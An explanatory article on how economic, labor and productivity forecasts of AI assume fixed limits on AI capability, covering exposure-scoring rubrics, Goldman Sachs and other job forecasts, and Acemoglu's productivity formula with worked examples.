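# Assumed limits on AI capability in economic, labor and policy forecasts

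## What a capability ceiling is and how to find one in a forecast

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists, banks, think tanks, international bodies and governments have published forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth, employment and public finances. Governments rely on some such forecast, even if only by default, when they write budgets and set pension promises. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of published forecasts for the coming decade at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

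Some of that spread comes from disagreements about economics, such as how fast firms reorganize around a new technology, and some from assumptions about AI itself. Many forecasters assume, often without writing it down, that AI will stay close to what it could do in one particular year. Such an assumption is a *capability ceiling*. To find one, it helps to know how a forecaster gets from a machine's abilities to a figure for national output.

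### From capability to output, jobs and budgets

The forecaster starts with what AI can do and works out which of the economy's tasks that covers. Economists call this *exposure*, the share of tasks or jobs that they judge AI able to speed up or perform. The forecaster then estimates *adoption*, which is how widely firms and workers use AI that already exists, and how much time or money they save on each task where they use it. Multiplying exposure, adoption and the saving per task gives a saving for the whole economy, from which the forecaster derives output, jobs and tax revenue.

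Suppose a forecaster judges that AI can do tasks accounting for 30% of all costs in a country, that firms will use it on 40% of those tasks within ten years, and that costs will fall by a quarter where they use it. Then 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03, so the country can make the same output for 3% less or, roughly, 3% more output for the same cost. If tax revenue moves in step with output, the treasury would expect about 3% more revenue in the tenth year than it would without AI. Estimating the effect on jobs requires one more assumption, because firms can use the saved work to produce more or to employ fewer people.

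Real economies are more complicated than a multiplication. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, divides the problem into capability, adoption, workflow change and aggregate effects, and points out that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns. Savings at early adopters may therefore be a poor guide to savings elsewhere. Lee also argues that the largest effects may come from reorganizing whole workflows, which a list of separate tasks does not capture. Still, any forecast of AI's effect on output depends on an assumption about each of these steps, including any it leaves out.

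### Units: productivity, percentage points, levels and rates

Most of the forecasts concern productivity, and there are two measures of it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labor productivity as real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all the measured inputs together, in the simplest version labor and capital. BLS relates the two as follows:

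growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour worked) + the contribution of a more skilled workforce

The middle term, *capital deepening*, matters for AI because a boom in data-center construction raises output per hour even if TFP stands still. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, found that capital deepening contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth in the 2010s and about 0.9 since 2023, while TFP growth improved only modestly. The size of a forecast therefore depends on whether it measures TFP or labor productivity. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft list of published estimates, includes an OECD forecast for the United States of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 in labor productivity.

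A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the example of inflation dropping from 3% to 2%, which is a fall of one percentage point but 33.3 percent. Likewise, if productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, it increases by 0.7 percentage points, or about 47 percent.

Syverson (2026) uses that rise to show how faster growth adds up, leaving GDP per person 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. The 0.7 points is a difference in *growth rate*, and the resulting 7% is a difference in *level*. If the faster growth ends after ten years, the country stays 7% ahead, but if it lasts for thirty, the lead is about 23% and still widening. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) likewise says that the slope of productivity matters more than its level in the long run.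 In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) forecasts an effect that is nearly all on the level of output. AI adds 1.5% to US output by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 in that forecast, but permanently raises yearly growth by less than 0.04 percentage points.

A total over several years is easy to confuse with a yearly rate. AI Frontiers describes a "25-fold difference" between the economists Daron Acemoglu, with a productivity gain of 0.71%, and Anton Korinek, with growth of 18%. But Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total and Korinek's is a yearly rate, so the gap per year is more than two hundredfold.

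### The ceiling, and two limits that are not ceilings

A capability ceiling is an assumption in a forecast that AI will not be able to do more than a given level or range of tasks within the forecast period. In the invented country, the 30% is a ceiling if the forecaster holds that share fixed for all ten years. The saving of a quarter is probably a ceiling too, since better AI would save more on each task.

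Slow adoption is different from a capability ceiling. Lee lists costs, missing data, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance among the things that hold back use, and all of these can persist however good the AI is. Electricity is the standard precedent. As Sytsma recounts, factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after factory owners had redesigned their floors around the new power source.

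An economist can therefore expect extremely capable AI and still forecast a small effect without assuming a capability ceiling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, calls people with this view "economic skeptics". It distinguishes between the dates when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it visibly changes the economy. One forecaster may expect artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and another may expect no major effect on labor until 2045, and both may be right. The length of the gaps between these dates is an open question. The report cites delays of two to four decades for electrification, but also notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months and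 that capable AI might help with its own deployment.

Economic bottlenecks are the other limit that people confuse with a ceiling. They apply even where AI is very capable and everybody wants to use it. Sytsma gives the example of electricity supply, since new power plants and transmission lines take years to approve and build. Economists also worry about weak links, which are tasks that AI cannot do and that hold down total output however productive other tasks become.

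In practice, a capability ceiling can be hard to distinguish from a limit on adoption, and a forecaster's label for a number does not settle which it is. Suppose the 40% for adoption came from a study of the tasks on which this year's AI is cheap and reliable enough to be worth buying. Better AI would raise that share, so part of the "adoption" figure is really a ceiling. Conversely, according to Cunningham, one set of European estimates by IMF economists accounts for regulation by halving AI's capabilities in the affected work. This treats a legal limit as a technical one, and better AI would not remove it.

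### A test for finding the ceiling

One question sorts out most of these cases. If AI became much better next year, which number in the forecast would change?

In the invented country, the numbers that should change if AI improves are the 30% and the saving of a quarter. The next step is to check whether the forecaster's method lets them change. If the forecaster holds them fixed, they set the ceiling, but if they rise year by year along some path, there is no ceiling below the top of that path. Sometimes no number should change, because the result depends on licensing law or the power grid. In that case the forecaster has assumed an economic limit and may not have assumed a capability ceiling.

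The same question gives a rough idea of how much a ceiling matters. If exposure in the example rises from 30% to 60% and nothing else changes, the gain doubles from 3% to 6% of output. If firms used AI on only 5% of the tasks it could do, doubling exposure would still double the gain, but only from just under 0.4% to 0.75%. The ceiling is the same in both versions, but low adoption keeps the result small in the second, so a critic of that forecast should question the adoption assumption first.

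### Five kinds of ceiling

A *fixed snapshot* arises when a forecaster applies measurements of what AI could do in one year to later years. For example, a bank's analysts might review 1,000 office tasks in 2026, find that chatbots do 300 of them well, and use those 300 to forecast output in 2036. The number of tasks chatbots do well ought to change over that decade, but the bank's method keeps it at 300.

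An *excluded domain* is a whole kind of work, such as physical labor or research, that the forecaster treats as unaffected by AI. A labor ministry might update its list of tasks every year but count only work at a computer. Better software would then raise the ministry's estimate, but a robot that cleans hotel rooms would not, because cleaners are assigned zero exposure every year. One forecast can contain several ceilings. According to Cunningham's summary, the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani in 2023 counted tasks only up to difficulty 4 on a seven-point scale and also left out outdoor and physical jobs.

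A *one-time gain* is a rise in the level of output that ends once firms have adopted existing AI, after which growth returns to its old rate. For example, a think tank might forecast that AI will make office staff 20% faster by 2034, and that productivity growth will return permanently to 1.5% a year from 2035. The capability ceiling is implicit in this growth path, which assumes that better AI will never start a second rise.

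Some forecasters publish a set of scenarios instead of one figure. The most capable AI in the set is the *top-scenario limit*. A government might publish three scenarios, ranging from "AI disappoints" to "AI matches a competent office assistant by 2035", none of which covers an AI that can run a research laboratory. This kind of ceiling is easy to miss because a range of scenarios seems to allow for uncertainty already.

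Finally, a forecast may have *no AI term*. For example, a budget office might project the next thirty years of tax revenue from average productivity growth over the past forty years, with no separate input for AI, which leaves no number to change in the test. But that average includes the contributions of computers and the internet, so the office has in effect assumed that AI will add about as much as earlier technologies did.

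### Stated and hidden ceilings

A ceiling is *stated* if the paper says that its result holds only for that level of AI, as in a summary that reads "these figures cover the AI of 2025 and will be too low if AI improves." It is *hidden* if readers can find it only in the inputs or the method. A footnote dating the exposure ratings to 2023 leaves the ceiling hidden, because readers still have to work out what follows from the date.

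Planners have long drawn this distinction. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a method, first developed for the military, of searching a finished plan for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success depends on them, and vulnerable to future events. The dangerous ones are those that nobody has written down. In late 2000 Dewar's team suggested to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed an endless economic boom. The planner seemed surprised, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar adds that explicit assumptions can become implicit as an organization forgets them. An economic forecast can lose its stated assumptions in a similar way when a ministry or a newspaper repeats the number without the sentence that limited it.

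*How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions* (2019) compares forecasts of German GDP with the assumptions behind them, and finds that over 75% of the squared forecast errors move together with squared errors in the assumptions. If every assumption were correct, the typical error would fall by about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.13%. These were annual forecasts of one familiar economy, and they do not show how much assumptions would matter in a ten-year forecast about AI.

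Continued progress is also an assumption. Sarma and colleagues say they largely assume that the current course of investment and improvement will persist, and acknowledge that a long stagnation would change their conclusions.

### When a ceiling is reasonable

When a researcher wants to know only what present AI is worth, for instance to advise a firm on whether to buy it, a ceiling defines the subject of the study. A ceiling can also be sensible over a short horizon. Cunningham notes that IMF economists who adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe used a horizon of five years instead of his ten, because the method does not capture long-term transformation.

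A more general defense is that present AI is the only AI anyone can measure. Lee observes that economists' estimates rest on observed conditions and become hard to extend once the set of tasks is changing. The alternatives are speculative. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, proposes reasoning from the computing needs of the human brain and arrives at a chance of at least 10% for human-level AI by 2030. The calculation depends on how much computing it would take to discover the right algorithm, and Erdil can only spread the probability evenly over fifteen or more orders of magnitude.

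Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do passably, and calls Acemoglu's estimate reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots). But Erdil objects to using it for a whole decade, when most of the gains should come from tasks that AI cannot yet do. Erdil's evidence is how earlier snapshots of AI's abilities fared. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, the researchers Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Advances in deep learning proved that wrong over the following decade. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

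How short a horizon has to be depends on how fast AI is improving. Sarma and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, it would double more than eight times within even the five-year horizon of the IMF economists.

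## Exposure scores and the job forecasts built on them

Most job forecasts represent AI's abilities with an exposure score for each occupation. Researchers make the score by listing the occupation's tasks, judging how exposed each one is to AI, and adding up the judgments. They assume some level of AI capability when they judge the tasks, and a forecaster who uses the score adopts the same assumption.

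### How researchers score an occupation

The list of tasks usually comes from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. An acute care nurse's tasks, for example, include setting up and monitoring ventilators, and an online merchant's include emailing customers to confirm a shipment.

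Raters label each task by following a rubric, which is a written set of instructions. The main test is whether a large language model (LLM) would cut the time the task takes by at least half at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Raters imagine a worker of average skill who has the LLM, a laptop and any existing software or hardware that the task mentions. They choose among four labels:

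- E0, no exposure: the LLM would not halve the time, or the task needs a lot of in-person contact.
- E1, direct exposure: the LLM alone would halve the time, as it might for translating a text or summarizing a medium-length document.
- E2, exposure through added software: the LLM alone might not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would. One example in the rubric is a tool that summarizes all earlier cases in an area of law and writes research memos for a law firm.
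- E3, exposure through images: the LLM would save significant time together with a system that can view, caption and create images.

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, collected one set of labels from people and another from OpenAI's model GPT-4. For the human set, they labeled the plainly physical activities themselves and hired contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models to label the rest. Most of the contractors did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, and the researchers warn that the contractors may have misjudged unfamiliar work. People and GPT-4 chose the same label about two-thirds of the time.

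The last step is to add up the labels for each occupation. The researchers fold E3 into E2 and compute three totals:

α = share of tasks labeled E1

β = α + half the share labeled E2

ζ = α + the whole share labeled E2

"GPTs are GPTs" treats α as a lower bound on exposure and ζ as an upper bound. In β, a task labeled E2, meaning it needs extra software, counts for half because somebody still has to pay for that software. Under the human labels, average exposure across all tasks is 15% for α, 31% for β and 47% for ζ.

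The headline figure depends heavily on which total is used. By the human labels, only 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed under α, but up to 49% have at least half exposed under ζ. Eloundou and colleagues report a figure in between in their summary, where about 19% of workers have at least half their tasks exposed. They also report that about 80% have at least a tenth exposed.

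### Which parts of the rubric are fixed in 2023

The instructions tell raters to consider OpenAI's most powerful LLM, but they describe a system with fixed limits that don't change as models improve. It handles only text, takes in at most 2,000 words and knows nothing from the past year unless the user supplies it. The paper explains that raters should think of the models then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family at the time of labeling, although the researchers were strongly influenced by what they had seen of GPT-4. The image system in E3 cannot watch video or read exact measurements from a picture. The worker has no physical tools beyond the laptop and any equipment named in the task.

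E2 is the forward-looking label because the software it assumes does not have to exist yet. That software can lift both the 2,000-word limit and the ban on recent facts, but the rater is still imagining new products built around a 2023 model, not a better model. The label also has no date, so a forecaster cannot tell from it when the software will arrive.

Under the in-person rule, raters must give E0 to any task that needs a high degree of human interaction, so no improvement in AI could change the label unless someone rewrote the rubric. This makes it an excluded domain, whereas the 2,000-word limit is part of a fixed snapshot of AI capability.

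Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their exposure measure. They don't predict when LLMs will develop or when firms will adopt them, and they write that their measure covers what is feasible now and will miss later changes. These limits become a problem when another forecaster applies the share of exposed tasks to the next ten years, as some economists have done in their productivity estimates.

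### One occupation, scored twice

A market research analyst finds out what customers want and what competitors are doing. The table applies the rubric to six of the job's typical tasks, though a full O*NET list would have many more. The middle column assumes the AI described in the 2023 rubric, and the right-hand column assumes one that can search the web, use a client's files and carry out a project over several days without help. The labels are illustrative.

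| Task | 2023 AI | AI that can carry out multi-day projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write up findings as a report | E1 | E1 |
| Draft a customer questionnaire | E1 | E1 |
| Collect competitors' current prices | E2 | E1 |
| Find trends in a client's sales records | E2 | E1 |
| Run a two-week study, from choice of method to recommendations | E0 | E1 |
| Present the findings to the client in person | E0 | E0 |

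If all six tasks have equal weight, α rises from 33% to 83%, β from 50% to 83% and ζ from 67% to 83%. The two-week study is hard to rate. A generous rater in 2023 might have imagined software that halved the time and chosen E2, which would have put ζ at 83% from the start. The assumed limit on AI capability is therefore much tighter in α than in ζ, and a critic who says that exposure scores ignore future AI should specify which total the forecaster used.

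The totals also don't reflect further time savings on tasks that already pass the halving test, because those tasks cannot score any higher. Writing the report gets E1 in both columns, whether the AI cuts two days of work to one day or to ten minutes. A forecaster who updates only the exposure score will therefore miss part of the effect of better AI, and has to update the saving per task as well.

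### Forecasts that hold AI's abilities fixed

Ten years before the OpenAI rubric, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Experts labeled the occupations they felt sure about, and a statistical model scored the others. The forecast's assumed limits on automation were three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that Frey and Osborne expected to stay hard for machines: perception and manipulation of objects, creative work, and work that depends on social skill.

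The assumed creative bottleneck did not last. By 2023, human raters for Eloundou and colleagues judged 69% of the tasks of poets, lyricists and creative writers directly exposed to an LLM, one of the highest shares of any occupation. After controlling for other measures of automation, the team found that occupations with higher Frey and Osborne scores tended to have *lower* exposure to LLMs. Part of the reason for this reversal is that Frey and Osborne included machines that do physical work, which the 2023 rubric excludes. Their 47% estimate was large even though it assumed limits on AI capability, so such limits can make a forecast identify the wrong jobs without making its total small.

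Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published Goldman Sachs' forecast in March 2023. They started from O*NET's 39 general work activities, such as "getting information", and judged that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) could do 13 of them. They assumed it could do these only up to difficulty level 4 on the 7-point scale O*NET uses to rate each activity in each occupation. For "getting information", reviewing a budget is level 4 and studying international tax law is level 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate any occupation in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor.

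With these inputs, AI could automate a quarter of current work in the United States, from 46% in office support to 1% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. Worldwide, the figure is 18%, equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. It is lower partly because the economists assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies.

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs turned exposure into a growth forecast by assuming that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half the workload is exposed, about 7% of US employment, and that most of them would find slightly less productive work elsewhere. They assumed that workers in partly exposed jobs, another 63%, would become more productive. They forecast that these changes would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth for ten years, starting when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology. They based the gain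 for partly exposed workers on studies of firms that adopted AI, all published between 2019 and 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have affected the results. They concede that generative AI is different enough to make such results hard to extrapolate.

Unusually, they also tested the limit they assumed for AI capability. The table shows the results when they change their assumption about the most difficult work AI can do, or include physical work.

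| Goldman's assumption about AI | Share of US work exposed | Extra productivity growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much less powerful (level 2) | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Baseline (level 4) | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Much more powerful (level 6) | 27% | 2.9 points |
| AI and robots automate physical tasks | 35% | no estimate |

Raising the difficulty limit from 4 to 6 barely changes exposure, probably because the AI is still confined to the same 13 activities. But it almost doubles the growth effect, presumably because more jobs cross the 50% line at which Goldman's economists count a worker as replaced. Adding physical work has a much larger effect on exposure. No scenario combines the two changes, so none covers an AI that can both study tax law and operate a robot.

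A difficulty cutoff also handles tasks that mix easy and hard work badly. Matuschak notes in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?* that O*NET rates "getting information" at 5.35 for a market research analyst, which is above Goldman's limit. The cutoff therefore implies that AI could not take over this task, although much of the work is surely easier than 5.35. If AI did that easier work, a large team could perhaps become a small one.

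Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) repeated the bank's exposure estimates from three years earlier, 300 million jobs worldwide and 25% of US work hours. It estimated that 6–7% of workers would be displaced over a ten-year transition. By the middle of the year, Briggs gave the figure as 9%, or 15 million US workers, on a Goldman Sachs podcast. Briggs multiplied the bank's forecast of a 15% productivity gain from full adoption of AI by the number of workers that past technologies displaced for each point of productivity. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the older estimate used the same 15%. The increase therefore does not come from assuming more capable AI.

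The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have both published global estimates of exposure to AI. In its 2025 index, the ILO found that one in four workers has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and that 3.3% of employment is in the most exposed group. The IMF's 2024 estimate was higher, about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies. IMF economists used a score that links AI applications to the human abilities each occupation needs, and then asked whether AI would be more likely to help or replace the worker. Neither estimate has a target year, because both describe existing jobs and roughly the AI available at the time. Reading the 3.3% as a forecast for 2035 means assuming a limit on AI capability that the ILO did not assume.

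### Forecasts that let ability rise or leave it open

The consulting firm McKinsey forecasts when work activities will be automated. Its analysts break these activities into 18 human capabilities, such as understanding language or fine motor skill, and estimate when machines will reach the required level in each. They then add time for developing products, for costs to fall below wages and for firms to adopt the technology. In the 2023 edition, they estimated that half of the work activities of that time would be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. That was about a decade earlier than McKinsey had estimated before generative AI. By late 2025, its analysts judged that existing technology, including robots, could in theory automate 57% of US work hours.

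This method sets no fixed limit on AI capability, because better AI would change the dates. Its assumption about how fast machines acquire each capability is open to question, and one round of new models shifted the answer by ten years. The growth forecast is still modest: Cunningham lists McKinsey's 2023 estimate for generative AI at 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year, with the lower end reflecting slow adoption.

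The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* combined employment data with a survey of what more than 1,000 large employers expected. It forecast 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones by 2030, a net gain of 78 million, with AI as only one cause among several. The forecast's limits on AI capability are whatever each personnel department imagined when it answered the survey, so readers cannot look them up. Those answers stay fixed as AI improves, and any change in expectations would appear only in the next survey.

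In January 2026 the World Economic Forum published four scenarios for jobs in 2030, which combine fast or slow progress in AI with a workforce that is or is not ready for it. AI advances exponentially in two of them, and in one of those it displaces workers faster than they can retrain. The scenarios therefore don't assume that AI capability stays fixed, but they still assume a limit on it, since even the fast ones describe an economy in which firms organize their work around human employees.

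The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) are the official US projections and are widely used by career advisers. Employment is projected to grow by 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5%, from 2025 to 2035, after growing 10.9% in the previous decade. Office and administrative support will shrink by 4.0%, while healthcare support will grow by 13.3%, mainly because the population is aging. AI appears partly as a source of demand, including demand for electricity, and employment in data centers and related services will rise by 25%.

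Analysts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics also adjust an industry's projected mix of occupations where they expect technology to change it, as in legal services. For details, the bureau refers readers to case studies based on its reading of the evidence as of June 2024. That is early for a projection to 2035, and readers cannot easily tell how far the analysts' views have changed since then, so it is unclear what limit on AI capability, if any, the projection assumes.

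BLS introduced exposure categories, from low to very high, alongside its projections. TechInformed reports that the categories combine five outside measures. Three compare AI's abilities with occupational tasks or abilities, and two use records of how people use the chatbots Claude and Copilot. The top group has 206 occupations, including web developers. The categories only rank occupations against one another, so the ranking would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every job. BLS also does not assume that high exposure means falling employment. It projects 7.3% growth for computer and mathematical occupations, twice the average.

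### What exposure does not predict

BLS has good reason to keep exposure scores separate from job forecasts. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. The score is the same whether an employer uses the saved time to halve a team of analysts or to take on twice as many studies.

On the same Goldman Sachs podcast, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson described what has to happen before an AI capability leads to job losses. Somebody has to give the AI the information it needs, which in a doctor's office means access to private records. The system also has to cost less than the worker, and Thompson's laboratory found that in many cases it would not. Even then, the effect depends on which part of the job is automated. An exposure score would count the work done by satellite navigation and by spell-checkers alike as automated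 tasks, but the two had opposite effects on wages. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job and wages fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, leaving fewer proofreaders, who earned more.

Outcomes so far differ a great deal among people with similar exposure, including by age, sex and education, which are not part of an occupation's exposure score. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After controlling for shocks to particular firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations held steady. The decline was concentrated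 where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, found a gap between the sexes within the most exposed occupations, due largely to workers without a bachelor's degree.

The total effect is still small. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the preceding year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The gap between these figures and the 300 million exposed jobs does not show that a prediction failed, because the 300 million was never a count of layoffs, and a count of layoffs leaves out young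 people whom firms did not hire.

Lichtenberg reports Briggs's finding that companies mostly automate routine jobs during recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. Low job losses during an expansion are therefore weak evidence that exposed jobs are safe or that there is a limit on AI's abilities.

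### Is physical and care work safe?

Nearly every exposure ranking puts manual and care jobs near the bottom, and many people conclude that those jobs are safe from AI. Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. In *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, Nordqvist (2026) notes that plumbers are near the bottom of several rankings but says the evidence points to "lower exposure, not immunity", because software can take over a tradesperson's paperwork and planning long before robots can do the physical work.

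The low exposure scores for physical and in-person work follow from the rules used to assign them, so they are not evidence that machines will be unable to do that work. The OpenAI rubric assumes the AI has no body and assigns E0 to tasks with a lot of in-person contact. Goldman's economists assumed that AI would not automate outdoor and physical jobs. When they dropped that assumption, exposure rose by ten percentage points, more than for any other change they tried. Acemoglu, whose forecasts are among the lowest, said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that combining AI with robotics is the biggest "wildcard" for jobs, because physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy.

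A better argument for expecting physical work to last longer is that evolution has had much more time to make human brains efficient at perception and movement than at abstract reasoning. Erdil concludes that AI should reach human level later in perception and movement than in scientific reasoning. One would infer the reverse from the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, in which occupations that rely on science skills are less exposed. Robots also have to be manufactured, delivered and repaired one by one, while a software company can offer a new model to every office at once. These are reasons to expect a delay, but they don't justify assigning physical work zero exposure through 2035 or 2045.

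Care work combines several limits. Lifting a patient is a physical task, and keeping a patient company is a social one. Acemoglu thinks AI models are already "not that bad" at some social tasks, but that customers would also have to become willing to accept a machine. Their reluctance is a limit on adoption, and it could persist however capable AI becomes. This may be the most durable argument that some human jobs will remain, but it covers only the parts of care in which people value a human presence, which may include a nurse's company at the bedside but not changing the sheets.

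Advice to retrain for such jobs has some support in the current labor market. Goldman Sachs reports 216,000 additional construction jobs linked to data centers since 2022 and expects the US power industry to need about 500,000 more workers by 2030. It also expects demand for cleaners and home health workers, though these jobs pay low wages. Its analyst Evan Tylenda doubts that displaced office workers are well suited to the work most in demand.

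So far, displaced workers do not seem to be making that move. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a job, that those aged 35 and over suffer most, and that displaced workers' new jobs tend to be exposed to AI too.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how long the worker needs the new job to last. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship have almost the lowest exposure in the OpenAI data, at 7% even under ζ, but they take years to learn. For a 55-year-old bookkeeper who can qualify as an electrician in a few years, it would be enough if robots couldn't do electrical work for another ten or fifteen years. A 20-year-old choosing the same trade needs it to last for more than forty years, and none of these scores was designed to forecast that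 far ahead. If millions of office workers also retrain for the trades, competition for jobs could lower pay there even if robots never do the work.

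## The productivity formula and its four inputs

Economists also use exposure scores to forecast productivity. The best-known forecast of this kind is by Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, who concludes that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. The figure comes from a formula with four inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks on which AI is profitable × saving in labor costs × labor's share of total costs

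Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula and estimated a gain ten times as large. Different assumptions about how good AI will become explain only part of the difference.

### From one task to the whole economy

Acemoglu models the economy as a large set of tasks that together produce one final good. Workers or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. AI can raise output in four ways: it can take over tasks from workers, make workers better at the tasks they keep, make machines better at the tasks they already do, or create new tasks. Acemoglu's forecast counts only the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this leaves out the most important channels, such as AI's effect on research.

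The derivation begins with a single task. Suppose that proofreading accounts for 1% of everything a country spends, and that AI makes it 10% cheaper. The country's total costs then fall by 0.1%, and TFP rises by about as much. Adding up such savings over all tasks gives the gain for the economy:

TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the fall in its cost)

Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. If AI saves about the same percentage on every task it affects, the sum reduces to the share of GDP affected times the average saving.

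Acemoglu then splits both factors in two. AI affects a task only if the task is exposed and using AI on it is profitable, so the share of GDP affected is the exposed share times the profitable share. Because AI saves on wages but not on buildings or equipment, the overall saving is the saving in labor costs times labor's share of total costs. For example, if wages are half of a firm's costs, cutting its wage bill by 27% cuts its total costs by 13.5%.

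The theorem is convenient because forecasters can use it without knowing how firms will rearrange their work. In a competitive economy, firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them from one task to another hardly changes total output. This does not hold when the change in technology is large.

Suppose an economy consists of courier firms that spend half their money on sorting parcels and half on delivering them, and every parcel needs both. If sorting becomes 1% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5%, as the theorem predicts. If sorting instead becomes twice as productive, its cost halves, total costs fall from 100 to 75, and the firms can handle a third more parcels for the same money. The theorem no longer gives a clear prediction of this gain. Multiplying sorting's share of costs by its 100% rise in productivity gives 50%, which is too high, while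 multiplying it by the 50% fall in cost gives 25%, which is too low.

Sorting's share of costs has also dropped, from a half to a third, so doubling its productivity again adds only 20%. Even if sorting became free, the firms could handle only twice the original number of parcels on the same budget, because delivery is a weak link. If AI could replace delivery instead, customers would shift their spending toward AI and its share would grow.

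These errors are negligible in Acemoglu's own forecast, in which AI cuts costs by about 14% in less than 5% of the economy. They grow with the size of the assumed change, so the formula is least reliable for forecasts about very capable AI.

### Three versions of Acemoglu's result

With Acemoglu's inputs, the calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

In the formula, 20% of US work is exposed to AI, and using AI is profitable for 23% of that work, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. Labor costs fall by 27% on those tasks, which lowers their total cost by 14.4%. The resulting productivity gain is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

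The formula has no term for time. Acemoglu judges that firms will take ten years to make the savings. If they made the same savings in five years, the yearly gain would be twice as large.

The 0.71% figure that AI Frontiers and others quote comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used a labor share of 0.57. For the published version, Acemoglu recalculated labor's share for the industries that contain the exposed tasks and got 0.535. A third figure, 0.53%, reflects smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

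All three refer to TFP. GDP rises more because firms also invest in equipment when productivity improves. Acemoglu estimates that the 0.66% TFP gain becomes a 1.16% GDP gain if the capital stock grows in proportion, and up to 1.56% if investment responds as it did to earlier automation.

### The exposed share

Acemoglu calculated the 20% using data from Eloundou and colleagues, whose rubric dates from 2023. Their data include GPT-4's ratings of how much of each task AI could do, in steps of 25%. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, and weighted occupations by the wages paid in them between 2019 and 2022.

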